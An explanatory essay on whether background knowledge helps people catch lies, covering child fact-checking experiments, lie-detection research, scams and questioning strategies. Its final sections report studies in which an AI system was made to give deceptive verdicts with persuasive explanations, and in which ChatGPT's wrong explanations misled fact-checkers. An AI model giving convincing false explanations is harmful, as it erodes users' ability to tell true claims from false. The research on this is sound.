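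People who know less may also trust a speaker for saying something informative. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* compared speakers who made informative claims with speakers who uttered tautologies, which are always true but tell the listener nothing. Children relied more on the informative claims, although they couldn't judge whether those claims were accurate. When they later needed the names of new objects, they preferred to ask the informative speakers, and by the age of five this preference showed up on every measure. This is a sensible way to find someone knowledgeable, but a liar can also make informative claims. A listener who knew the subject would have some chance of noticing that the details were wrong.

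### Children who have a reason to check

Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, came closest to separating knowledge from suspicion. They recruited 60 children aged four to six in parks around San Francisco Bay and split them into two groups of 30. Each child judged 12 statements about animals in an electronic book. One group heard only true statements, while the other heard four plainly false ones, such as the claim that zebras have red and green stripes. Children in this second group spotted most of the errors, judging an average of 8.4 out of 10 statements correctly.

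The next chapter of the book was about "zorpies", aliens that the researchers had invented so that no child could know anything about them. The children saw 20 zorpies wearing sunglasses and heard that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses. They could take off as many pairs as they liked before deciding whether the statement was true. Children who had heard only true statements about animals checked 2.17 zorpies on average, and those who had heard some false ones checked 6.63. A few children who checked up to 20 raised the second average, and the estimated typical difference was only one zorpie. But the groups still differed clearly when the researchers counted any number above eight as eight.

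The two groups knew equally little about zorpies, so the difference came from the animal statements. Knowing about zebras gave one group a reason to doubt the next thing they heard. Ruth similarly doubted the seller's claim about accidents because of what he had said about smoke. The researchers' pictures also showed what the animals looked like, so the children did not have to rely on memory to catch the errors. Orticio and colleagues expect that children would not check more after errors they can't detect. If so, a child who knew nothing about animals and had no pictures would have been as trusting about the zorpies as the first group.

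A second experiment, with 62 children aged four to seven, varied the share of false animal statements from none to 80%. The statements appeared as separate search results, each in a different voice. The more falsehoods the children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, although the evidence for this was weaker than in the first experiment. Older children adjusted their checking more than younger ones did. The zorpie claim came in another new voice, which suggests that the children became more careful about the search results as a whole, including speakers who had not yet said anything false.

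All the zorpies had three eyes, so the experiments measured how much children check but not whether checking helps them detect a lie. Orticio and colleagues estimated this with a simulation in which some zorpies contradicted the claim. For example, if two of the 20 zorpies are exceptions, a child who checks two zorpies has a 19% chance of finding at least one exception, compared with 59% for a child who checks seven.

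Levine found that suspicious listeners usually reject some true claims, but these children rarely did. In the first experiment, 57 of the 60 correctly accepted the claim, because they could look under the glasses before deciding. By contrast, adults who get used to a mostly false news feed mistake more true headlines for false ones, according to research that Orticio and colleagues cite. They also mention a finding that blatant misinformation makes adults less susceptible to subtler kinds, but recent attempts to replicate it failed.

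### Adults who know better

Repetition makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that people knew to be false. Adults evidently don't always use what they know. The relevant belief may not come to mind, as Sperber and colleagues would expect, and people can then accept a familiar falsehood.

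But a statement can become more believable and still seem false. Suppose, for illustration, that repeating a claim doubles a listener's odds that it is true. A listener who began at 50% moves to 67%, and one who began at 5% moves to about 10%. Repetition has influenced both, but only the first now thinks the claim is probably true. The illusory truth effect shows that knowledge doesn't protect people completely, but it may still protect them a good deal.

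Even when people notice an error, they do not always choose a more accurate source. *Trust issues* tested how adolescents choose between online sources, some of which contained semantic errors, where the meaning of a statement is wrong. Adolescents who could identify the inaccurate web page still did not choose the accurate one more often than chance, apparently because they did not consider overall accuracy when choosing.

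Motivated reasoning could even make knowledge a disadvantage. If people use what they know to defend what they want to believe, the best informed will have the most to defend it with. Someone who knows how garages work can think of more ways for an invoice to go missing than Colin can. But in surveys and experiments on political beliefs, it is often unclear whether people have reasoned their way to a falsehood or are just repeating their side's position. In *Betting on Scams*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2025) describes a study from early 2017, when Donald Trump's representatives were claiming that his inauguration had drawn the largest crowd ever. Researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's first, and asked which showed more people. A substantial minority of Trump voters picked the photograph with the smaller crowd. Levy finds it implausible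 that they saw more people in it and thinks they were expressing support for the president.

Insincere answers also complicate studies that compare how much people know with how many false claims they believe. In a survey Levy cites from the COVID-19 pandemic, 4% of Americans reported gargling with or drinking household cleaners. When other researchers repeated the question with added checks, some of the people who said yes also said they had died of a heart attack. Almost all of the yes answers turned out to be random or apparently insincere.

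People who answer at random do badly on a knowledge test and also endorse many false claims. Suppose that 50 of the 100 lowest scorers answer at random and endorse half the false claims, while the other 50 endorse none. The group as a whole will endorse 25% of the false claims. This would appear to show that people who know less believe more falsehoods, even if nobody in the group believed any.

Even when everyone answers honestly, people who know a lot about a subject often have more schooling or reason better than people who know little. They also differ in age. Any of these differences could make them harder to deceive. To isolate the effect of knowledge, a researcher would have to compare people who are alike in these ways, or teach the subject to a randomly chosen half of the participants before trying to mislead everyone. Orticio and colleagues also used random assignment, but they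 varied the children's reasons for suspicion, and none of the children knew anything about zorpies.

### Are people gullible at all?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are harder to deceive than most researchers in this field assume. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he starts with the evolutionary argument that communication can last only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. Humans depend on what others tell them far more than chimpanzees do, which usually ignore a person pointing to where something is. Mercier concludes that humans must be good at telling useful messages from harmful ones, because otherwise being so open to communication would harm them.

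He accepts that people now live in a very different environment, where they often can't tell where information comes from or argue with the person providing it. But he thinks their main error is rejecting the truth. Nearly all people who refuse vaccines or think that an election was fraudulent have heard the correct account and did not believe it. Rejecting the truth is as much a failure of discernment as believing a lie, and warning people to trust less would make this failure worse.

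In Mercier's view, the falsehoods that spread are mostly ones that fit what people already find intuitive. Ignorance can therefore make people easier to deceive. Those who have never learned any astronomy would readily believe that the earth is flat, because it looks flat and they lack the knowledge to correct that impression. But they would still doubt a speaker who contradicted what they see every day.

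Mercier also argues that people often profess strange beliefs without really holding them. Levy repeats Mercier's example of a 1969 rumour in Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping girls. Even at the rumour's height, people who claimed to believe it did little more than stop and stare at the shops. Someone who truly believed that a shop was holding kidnapped girls would surely have done more.

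The evolutionary argument, however, is about whether listening to others is beneficial on average. Colin has gained so much from listening to people over his life that he should keep doing so even if it once leads him to buy a bad car. The argument therefore can't show that he is hard to deceive about engines, since he has rarely had to judge anyone's claims about them.

The philosopher Joseph Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, objects that Mercier and other supporters of epistemic vigilance have shown that people judge speakers, but not that they judge them accurately. He points to decades of research in which people trying to tell lies from truths were rarely right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He also doubts that the studies of children show they are skilled at finding honest informants, since adults lack that skill.

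Most of Shieber's evidence on deception concerns how speakers look and sound, so it does little to undermine the plausibility check. If anything, it makes background beliefs more important. Ruth would probably be little better than Colin at reading the seller's face, but she can look at the exhaust instead.

### Scams that the victim doubts

Many frauds work in the way the models predict. Levy mentions criminals who divert a client's payment into their own account by sending an email that appears to come from the solicitor. Nothing the client believes contradicts the email. A client who had heard of this fraud would have a reason to ring the solicitor before paying.

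Researchers could survey people targeted by a scam to see whether those who had already heard of it lost money less often. But people who read about scams may be more cautious anyway, and victims may forget whether they had heard of the scam beforehand. A lower rate of loss among people who had heard of the scam would be some, but not conclusive, evidence that the knowledge protected them.

Levy is more interested in scams with stories so implausible that hardly anyone should believe them. One of his examples, from a book by Becky Holmes, is Eve, who was lonely and in poor health when she met "Michael" on a dating app. He said he was a soldier the United Nations had posted to South Sudan, sent her a photograph of a box of gold bars, and asked for £5,000 to transport the gold to England. She refused but repeatedly sent smaller sums, including £1,200 towards his journey to join her. He then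 claimed to be stuck at Tel Aviv airport without a passport. Finally, she received a message saying he would be killed unless she paid a ransom of about £10,000.

Levy uses an argument from the computer scientist Cormac Herley to explain why an implausible story can help a scammer. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time. Suppose a plausible email brings 1,000 replies, of which ten lead to a payment, and an implausible one brings 50, of which eight do. If each reply takes an hour, the plausible email earns ten payments for 1,000 hours' work, and the implausible one earns eight for 50. The implausible email saves time because people who would have become suspicious later don't reply.

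People who have heard of the scam are presumably among the first to drop out, so those who remain will tend to know less about it. Victims could therefore know unusually little about the scam even if the great majority of people who know just as little delete the email. Scammers also select people by their circumstances. Some approach fraud victims who have just described their losses on internet forums and offer to recover the money for a fee. These victims know more about fraud than they did before, but the loss may have left them desperate and unsure of their own judgement.

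Levy doesn't think there are enough credulous people to account for all the scammers. He suggests that many victims never fully believe the story but gamble that it might be true. Suppose Eve would have valued a real relationship with Michael at £60,000. Sending £1,200 would then be worth it, on average, if there were more than a 2% chance that he was real and that the money would bring him to her. She could therefore decide to send the money even if she were nearly certain that he was a fraud.

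Levy isn't satisfied with this calculation, because people who spend a few pounds on a lottery ticket won't spend thousands at similar odds. He thinks the difference is in what the victim is betting on. A lottery player hopes to become rich later, whereas Eve could hope that a man who loved her already existed. Imagining this was rewarding in itself, and each payment made it easier to imagine, because she took the payment as a sign that she believed in him.

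The obvious alternative explanation is that Eve partly believed Michael and acted on that belief. Levy replies that when stakes are high and people are paying attention, they act on what they consider most probable. But this can't be true in general, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Ordinary partial belief may therefore explain more than Levy allows. He calls his hypothesis speculative and proposes an experiment to test it. In it, a partner known to lie a certain share of the time would tell players that they had already won some hidden money. Levy predicts that players would bet more on this being true than on a card draw with the same odds.

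On either explanation, a victim can lose money without being fully deceived, because she never comes to believe the story. A count of fraud victims can therefore include people who were not fully deceived. Knowledge can also make a listener doubt a false story without protecting her money. A warning that lowered Eve's confidence in Michael from 50% to 5% would have made her much less deceived, but she might have paid him anyway.

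Phone scammers persuaded Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist who had written a weekly column for the *New York Times*, to hand a stranger $50,000 in cash in a shoe box. They began with a plausible story about identity theft and knew her address and Social Security number. They kept her on the phone for nearly five hours and told her to speak to no one. By the end she told the man on the line that she didn't believe he was a CIA agent, but she still did what he asked. Her knowledge of finance didn't help her, perhaps because the lie was about who was calling, and by then she was too tired and frightened to think clearly.

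Eve had weeks to think, and nobody was keeping her on the phone. She realised that Michael was a fraud only when she contacted the police about the supposed kidnapping and they showed her a reverse image search of his photographs.

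## How do people find out that they have been lied to?

Eve learned the truth about Michael from the police and an image search, weeks after his first lies. Most laboratory studies of lie detection rule out such discoveries. In the standard design, researchers ask some people to lie and others to tell the truth, usually while recording them. Judges who have never met the speakers then watch or listen, and say straight away whether each statement is a lie. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges can't ask anyone else, look for evidence or return to the question a week later.

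*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of research on how well people detect lies, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 speakers. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Because they believed the other 53% of the lies, they were only 8 percentage points more likely to believe a true statement than a lie.

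An impression that somebody is lying is therefore weak evidence that they are. Judges thought that 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths were lies, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If Colin was 50% sure that the seller was lying, and then felt that the man looked shifty, he should become only 55% sure.

Hardly anyone seems to do much better. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual score in these studies was about 75%, no higher than the top score would have been if everyone had guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

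One explanation for why people fail to detect lies, described in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), is that they have false ideas about how liars behave, such as expecting them to fidget and avoid eye contact. But even correct ideas wouldn't help much, because liars behave so much like honest people. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) cites several meta-analyses that found only weak links between behaviour and lying, and another that found limited gains from training people to watch for such signs. Knowing the speaker may not help either. Vrij (2004) finds no real support for the assumption that lies are easier to detect in friends or lovers than in strangers.

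ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) dissent in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All*. They argue that people do register lies, but unconsciously, and become aware of them only when being deceived would cost more than showing distrust. If so, the standard experiment underestimates people, because a judge who believes a recorded lie usually loses nothing. Colin, with money at stake, might do better. But high stakes also affect honest speakers, and Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed.

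### Lies that people remember discovering

For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had recently found out about. The students described the lie, their relationship to the liar, how they had found out and how long it had taken. The researchers then sorted the answers by method of discovery.

Other researchers have since repeated the study. Novotny, Carr and colleagues asked 75 students the same question (*How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, 2018). Buckley and Fränz asked international military officers at a postgraduate school in California about lies at work, and 29 of them described one (*Deception Detection*, 2016).

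| How the lie came to light | Park and colleagues (194 lies) | Novotny and colleagues (75 lies) | Buckley and Fränz (29 lies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from a third party | 32.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| Physical evidence | 18.0% | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Confession | 13.9% | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| Conflict with prior knowledge | 2.1% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Behaviour at the time of the lie | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% |
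| A combination of these | 30.9% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Other | 1.0% | 0% | 6.9% |

Few of the students caught a liar by behaviour alone. Behaviour played a part in only 11.3% of discoveries, even when Park's team included cases that combined it with other evidence. The officers cited behaviour more often, at 17.2%, but that figure represents only five people. Most of the lies the students discovered came from friends, partners or relatives and took hours, weeks or months to come to light.

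Only four of Park's 194 answers described a lie discovered solely through a conflict with prior knowledge, which seems to be evidence against the idea that Ruth's knowledge protects her. But some of the 60 combinations may have included such a conflict. Liars also have good reason to avoid subjects the listener knows well. And a listener who sees through a lie immediately, as Ruth did, may not remember it later as a discovery.

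### Suspecting and discovering

Novotny and colleagues thought the original question had shaped the answers. People who say they have "discovered" a lie usually mean that they have proof, and a blush or a long pause doesn't prove anything. So they asked another 83 students how they had come to suspect a lie. Of these, 43% cited the liar's behaviour, compared with 1.3% of those who described a discovery. Novotny and colleagues concluded that a liar's behaviour often prompts people to look for evidence. For instance, a man blushes as he says he missed a party because he was ill, so the host asks around and hears that he was at a different one.

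Masip and Sánchez re-examined these data in *How People Really Suspect Lies* (2019). They agreed that behaviour matters more for suspecting a lie than for discovering one, but disagreed that it is the main trigger of suspicion. The original counts narrowly support them. Behaviour made 36 students suspicious, while 38 named a single source of another kind, such as physical evidence or a conflict with something they knew. The answers also don't show that the behaviour was a reliable clue. People who have since learned of a lie may remember nervousness that they never saw, and the students did not report times when a blush made them suspect an honest person.

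People's general beliefs about how to detect lies don't seem to match their experience of detecting them. In 2015, Masip and Herrero asked police officers and other adults how lies can be detected, and the participants mostly named behavioural clues. When the same people described how they had actually detected a lie, they mostly mentioned other kinds of information.

Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do*, repeated this with 70 students, mostly of criminology. Of the 26 who described a particular lie, only 19% had earlier named any way of detecting lies other than behaviour and lie-detector measurements, not counting a few unclassified answers. But when they described what had happened, 73% mentioned evidence, other people's reports or similar information. Across all 70 students, however, behavioural clues outnumbered the rest. This was unexpected,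 because in four earlier studies combined, 82% of the clues were non-behavioural and 17% were behavioural.

Sánchez and Masip suspect that many students listed what made them suspicious as well as what exposed the lie. One student had a friend who was evasive about a visit to the doctor, which led the student to ask the friend's sister. The sister revealed that the friend was having tests for suspected breast cancer. The student later confronted the friend, who admitted hiding it.

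To avoid relying on old memories, Sánchez, Masip and Herrero asked students to fill in an online survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies, 41 of which they had discovered without first suspecting anything. Of the clues that exposed those 41 lies, 83% were non-behavioural. The most common of these was tangible evidence. Conflict with something the student already knew was second, at 23%, ahead of information from third parties. Prior knowledge was thus more important than in Park's study.

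In the other 26 cases, the students had become suspicious and tried to find out more. They watched the speaker's behaviour and looked for other information, but the second approach worked better. Of the 19 strategies they named as the most useful, 14 were aimed at non-behavioural information and only four at behaviour.

The students detected 43% of the lies within ten minutes, much faster than the participants in Park's study did. One possible reason is that a diary includes small lies that people soon forget. The students typically rated the importance of the lie's subject as 2 out of 5. Someone asked to recall a single lie may think of a more serious one that the liar worked harder to hide.

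### Lies that nobody discovers

All these studies leave out lies that were never discovered. Suppose people hear 1,000 lies and discover 100 of them, 32 through a third party. A survey would correctly find that third parties exposed 32% of the discovered lies. That figure would be the same whether ten or 10,000 lies went undiscovered, so it can't show how often people are deceived.

It also can't show which method works best. People talk to mutual acquaintances all the time but seldom search for documents, so third parties could expose more lies even if searching for documents succeeded more often when people tried it. The delays are probably too short as well, because a student of 20 can't describe a lie that she will discover at 40.

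Another five students signed up for the diary study but reported nothing. Four later said they had not discovered any lies in those ten weeks. Perhaps nobody lied to them, or they believed every lie they heard.

People can also wrongly conclude that they have been lied to. The students in the diary study were very confident that the statements were lies, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, but the researchers did not check, so some of the "liars" may have been telling the truth.

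### Giving listeners the facts

In an experiment, researchers know which statements are lies, so they can count the lies that judges believe and the truths they reject. They can also vary what the judges know, as Blair, Levine and Shaw did in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010). According to Sánchez and colleagues, across eight experiments, judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also had background information about the situation were right 75% of the time.

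This comes close to directly testing the difference between Ruth and Colin. If the judges were equally accurate about lies and truths, a verdict from the first group would have a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and one from the second group a ratio of 3. The better-informed judges could compare what the speaker said with facts about the situation, as Ruth does when she compares the seller's explanation with the colour of the smoke.

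In a 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues, people judged whether speakers were lying. Judges who could only see the speaker were right 51% of the time. Those who also knew whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time, and those who knew the incentive but did not see the speaker were right 97% of the time. Watching the speaker apparently distracted people from the incentive, which was much better evidence.

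Incentives are seldom so informative in ordinary life. A seller gains by calling a car sound whether or not it is, so a buyer learns little from knowing what the seller wants. The judges in these experiments also received relevant information from the researchers. Outside the experiments, listeners must already know the relevant facts and think of them at the right moment. The experiments therefore show how much knowledge can help, but not how often people have it when they need it.

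### Holding back the evidence

A listener who lacks the facts can ask for them, but this doesn't necessarily help. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* reports that people who have heard someone question a speaker are more likely to believe the answer, but their accuracy does not improve.

However, judges' accuracy depends heavily on which questions the interviewer asks, and a bad set of questions can make them less accurate than chance. In Levine (2023), *Deception detection and question effects*, 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans. Their accuracy was only about 30% with some types of question but as high as 65% with others. Buckley and Fränz report a similar pattern for recorded interviews about cheating. Experts were right 36% of the time with one set of questions and 76% with another, while non-experts were right 39% and 81% of the time.

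One way to make questions more revealing is to hold back evidence until the speaker has committed to a story. Researchers call this the strategic use of evidence, and Maria Hartwig and colleagues studied it in police interviews in 2006. Suppose that Colin has obtained the garage's report, which says that the engine burns oil, and that the seller doesn't know he has it. He could proceed as follows:

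1. He asks an open question, such as what problems the car has had lately. An honest seller has no reason to hide the garage's findings. A dishonest one wants to hide them and doesn't know that Colin has seen them, so he will probably leave them out.
2. He asks narrower questions without revealing the report. Has a garage looked at the engine this year? Did the seller take the car in himself, and did he speak to the mechanic? The answers rule out innocent explanations, such as that his brother took the car in and never passed on the result.
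3. He shows the seller the report. If the seller has denied that any garage found a fault, he now has to explain both the fault and the denial.

If Colin had shown the seller the report first, he could have made up a story to fit it, perhaps that another garage had since repaired the engine. An honest seller whose engine really had been repaired would say the same, so Colin would learn very little from the answer.

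Some invented numbers show how much the order can matter. Suppose that 60% of dishonest sellers will contradict the report if they don't know about it, and that 5% of honest sellers will too, because they have forgotten or misunderstood what the garage said. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises Colin's suspicion that the seller is dishonest from 50% to 92%. If the seller's account agrees with the report, his suspicion falls to 30%, so the method also helps honest sellers. But if both kinds of seller see the report first and only 5% of each contradict it, a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Colin's suspicion stays at 50%.

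The second step deals with the problem Gershman described, in which people keep a belief despite contrary evidence by blaming another assumption instead. Without this step, Colin might accept the story about the brother because he can't judge how likely it is. By asking first, he gets the seller to rule that story out.

Direct questions also help against selective truth. If the seller talks only about the safety inspection, he says nothing that the report could contradict. When Colin asks what the garage found, the seller has to reveal the fault, lie about it or visibly avoid the question.

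Colin can do all this without understanding engines if the report is clear. But he needs the report, and the seller must not suspect that he has it. A careful liar might also say he can't remember what the garage told him, which is hard to disprove.

### Why general suspicion is a poor substitute

A buyer without any evidence could decide to be more suspicious, but Levine found that suspicion improves accuracy on lies and reduces accuracy on truths by about as much. If a warning made Bond and DePaulo's judges call an extra 10 of every 100 statements lies, whether or not the statements were true, the judges would recognise 57% of lies instead of 47%, but only 51% of truths instead of 61%. With equal numbers of lies and truths, they would be right 54% of the time with or without the warning.

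Outside the laboratory, lies and truths are rarely equal in number. Park and Levine proposed a simple formula for this:

overall accuracy = (accuracy for truths × share of truths) + (accuracy for lies × share of lies)

The same warning lowers accuracy from about 60% to 52% when 90% of statements are true, but raises it from 51% to 55% when only 30% are true. Suspicion therefore helps most where lies are common, but Levine thinks most communication is honest. Where 90% of statements are true, someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time but would fall for every lie.

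Suspicion is more useful when it leads someone to look for evidence. If Colin feels uneasy about the seller, he can ring the garage instead of relying on his impression of the man. The diary students discovered 26 of the lies they reported this way. They were asked to report only lies, though, so nobody knows how often they suspected an honest person, checked and found they were wrong.

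## Do explanations help a listener catch a false claim?

Instead of ringing the garage, Colin could ask the seller why he thinks the smoke is only condensation. Suppose the seller answers that the car has stood outside unused for a week, water has collected in the exhaust, and the engine is now boiling it off. Colin still knows nothing about exhaust smoke, but he saw the seller drive past in the car yesterday, so he knows the first reason is false.

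An explanation can therefore expose a lie even to a listener who knows nothing about its subject, because it breaks the claim into premises and steps, and the listener may know something about one of them. But each premise is also a new assertion, so a buyer who hadn't seen the car yesterday would only have heard three more plausible statements.

The Bovens and Hartmann model can show both effects. As in Colin's first calculation, a buyer who starts out 50% sure of the claim and 50% sure that the seller is reliable is 75% sure of the claim after hearing it without a reason. In this model a reliable speaker never gives a false reason, so once Colin finds that the seller's reason is false, his trust drops to zero and his belief in the claim returns to 50%. He has learned that the seller is unreliable, but not that the engine burns oil, since a car that was out yesterday can also steam on a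 cold morning.

The effect on the other buyer depends on how hard he thinks it is to invent an explanation. If he thinks a reliable seller is twice as likely as an unreliable one to have this explanation ready, his trust in the seller rises to 67% and his belief in the claim to 83%. If he thinks any liar could make it up just as easily, his belief should stay at 75%.

### True and false verdicts, with and without reasons

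In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much an explanation adds to a plain verdict. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true); 589 rated news headlines and the others rated trivia. After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. About half the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the rest also saw a sentence or two of reasons. Half of the verdicts were deceptive, calling a true statement false or a false one true.

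One of the false trivia statements was that K is worth four points in Scrabble. The deceptive explanation was that all consonants except B are worth four points. A listener who has forgotten the value of K but remembers that Z is worth ten can reject the explanation, while one who has never played may come away with a false belief about nearly every consonant.

The peer-reviewed version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the headlines. The average ratings below are sums of coefficients from its regression. Discernment is the difference between the average ratings for true and false headlines.

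| Verdict from the AI system | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

A deceptive label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with an honest label. Adding explanations increased this difference by 0.32 points, to 1.03. Most of the increase came from deceptive explanations, which raised belief by 0.25 points compared with a deceptive label alone. The rest came from honest explanations, which slightly lowered belief in false headlines.

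Participants who read deceptive explanations believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. Their average rating for false headlines was still below the midpoint of 3, so the main harm was that they believed true headlines less.

Explanations improved discernment by 0.22 points when the system's verdict was honest and reduced it by 0.50 points when it was deceptive. If these effects did not depend on how often the system deceived people, its explanations would improve discernment on average only when more than 69% of its verdicts were honest.

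For trivia, by contrast, a deceptive label alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, to 3.48, and an explanation added nothing measurable. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, with average ratings of 2.25 and 2.71 out of 5, so they may have followed the label because they lacked the knowledge to check it. Many of the false headlines were also outlandish, such as a report that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, and a label alone is unlikely to convince many people of such claims.

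### What protected the participants

Self-rated knowledge did not protect participants from deceptive explanations. In Danry and colleagues' regression, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.16 points less when they saw deceptive labels, but only 0.05 points less when they saw deceptive explanations. The explanations thus seem to have removed a small advantage without creating a disadvantage, so the regression doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that self-rated knowledge may even have made people easier to fool. Feeling knowledgeable is also different from being knowledgeable, and a test of what participants actually knew might have identified people like Ruth.

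The cognitive reflection test measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Participants who scored well on it were not clearly better protected against deception. Participants who trusted AI systems more were more easily misled by deceptive labels, but explanations did not increase this difference.

The quality of the reasoning did matter. A listener needs knowledge of the subject to doubt an explanation's premises, but can often notice without it that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One false headline was that Anthony Fauci, the American infectious disease expert, had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the deceptive explanation was that he had been honoured for his research on HIV. Even a reader who had never heard of Fauci could see that being honoured for HIV research doesn't show he won that prize.

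For false headlines, logically invalid explanations like this one raised belief by 0.35 points less than valid ones. The total effect was about one point, so the invalid explanations still persuaded people. The evidence is limited because only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, and each had one deceptive explanation. The researchers classified four of these explanations as valid and seven as invalid, so the difference may partly come from the headlines themselves. For true headlines, validity made no clear difference.

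Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could make them harder to deceive. But a liar can easily make an argument valid by inventing premises. For example, the false premise that every consonant in Scrabble except B is worth four points implies that K is worth four points. To reject that explanation, a listener has to know some of the game's letter values.

Longer deceptive explanations were less effective at reducing belief in true headlines, with each extra word leaving belief about 0.03 points higher. That would make sense if each added claim gave readers another chance to notice something wrong. But length made no clear difference for false headlines.

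### Reasons that explain nothing

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but contains no real information. As Danry and colleagues recount, Ellen Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people were more likely to comply with a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. If people react to claims in the same way, a liar could benefit from giving almost any reason for a false claim.

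But people can do what somebody asks without believing the reason given. They may grant a small favour because refusing is awkward. The trivia results are evidence against explanations having a general effect on belief, since adding one to a deceptive label had no further effect. Invalid explanations also had a weaker effect on false headlines, which suggests that at least some participants paid attention to the content.

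### Are deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did. For false headlines, participants moved their ratings by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. For true headlines, the figures were 0.94 and 0.54. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not committed to it before seeing the data.

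The comparison is also unfair to honest explanations, because people who are already right have less room to move. After an honest explanation of a false headline, participants rated it 1.61 on average. Their ratings had moved by an average of 0.39, so they must have started at an average of 2.0 or below. An honest explanation could lower that average by at most one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three or more. Honest explanations moved ratings at least 39% of the available distance, and deceptive ones at most 23%. A better test would use statements that participants initially rate close to 3.

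The explanations were not typical of either honest or deceptive speakers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for every headline. The researchers ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, checked the best ones by hand, and then removed some to get similar numbers of valid and invalid explanations. As a result, 14 of the 28 honest explanations for headlines were logically invalid, and a competent fact-checker would have written better ones. For example, the honest explanation for why Fauci had not won the Nobel Peace Prize was that Barack Obama had won it in 2009.

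The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper with a more cautious title, in which deceptive systems are "just as convincing as honest" ones. The experiment gives good evidence that false explanations can persuade people, but little evidence that they are more persuasive than true ones.

### When the explanation is convincingly wrong

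An explanation can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. The researchers had given ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia, and its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

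Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 59% to 74%. But this average hides a large difference:

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Claim and arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, participants would have done better without its help. They spent about as long on its wrong explanations as on its correct ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more attention. Some said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Others said they knew nothing about the topic, so they trusted ChatGPT.

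Participants who rejected a wrong explanation usually knew no more about the subject than those who accepted it. In 41% of these cases, they had noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, which is in New York. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

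Participants' existing beliefs sometimes misled them. When they rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason was personal knowledge or a guess (46%). One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered the room from a tour of the prison.

Another group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. They were less likely to be misled when ChatGPT was wrong, but they also benefited less when it was right. ChatGPT's single explanations were right 78% of the time, and on these figures, showing both sides gives better results only if that rate is below 60%.

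Arguments for and against a claim do not help a listener who can't tell which is correct. For example, ChatGPT argued both sides of the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third for wins among baseball managers. Its argument in favour repeated that he was third, while its argument against put him fifth, and a reader who doesn't follow baseball has no way to choose between them. Participants mostly chose the side that seemed stronger, though in about a quarter of cases both explanations pointed to the same answer, which gave them a useful clue. The same model wrote both arguments, and neither side could question the other, so this was not a debate between two informed speakers.

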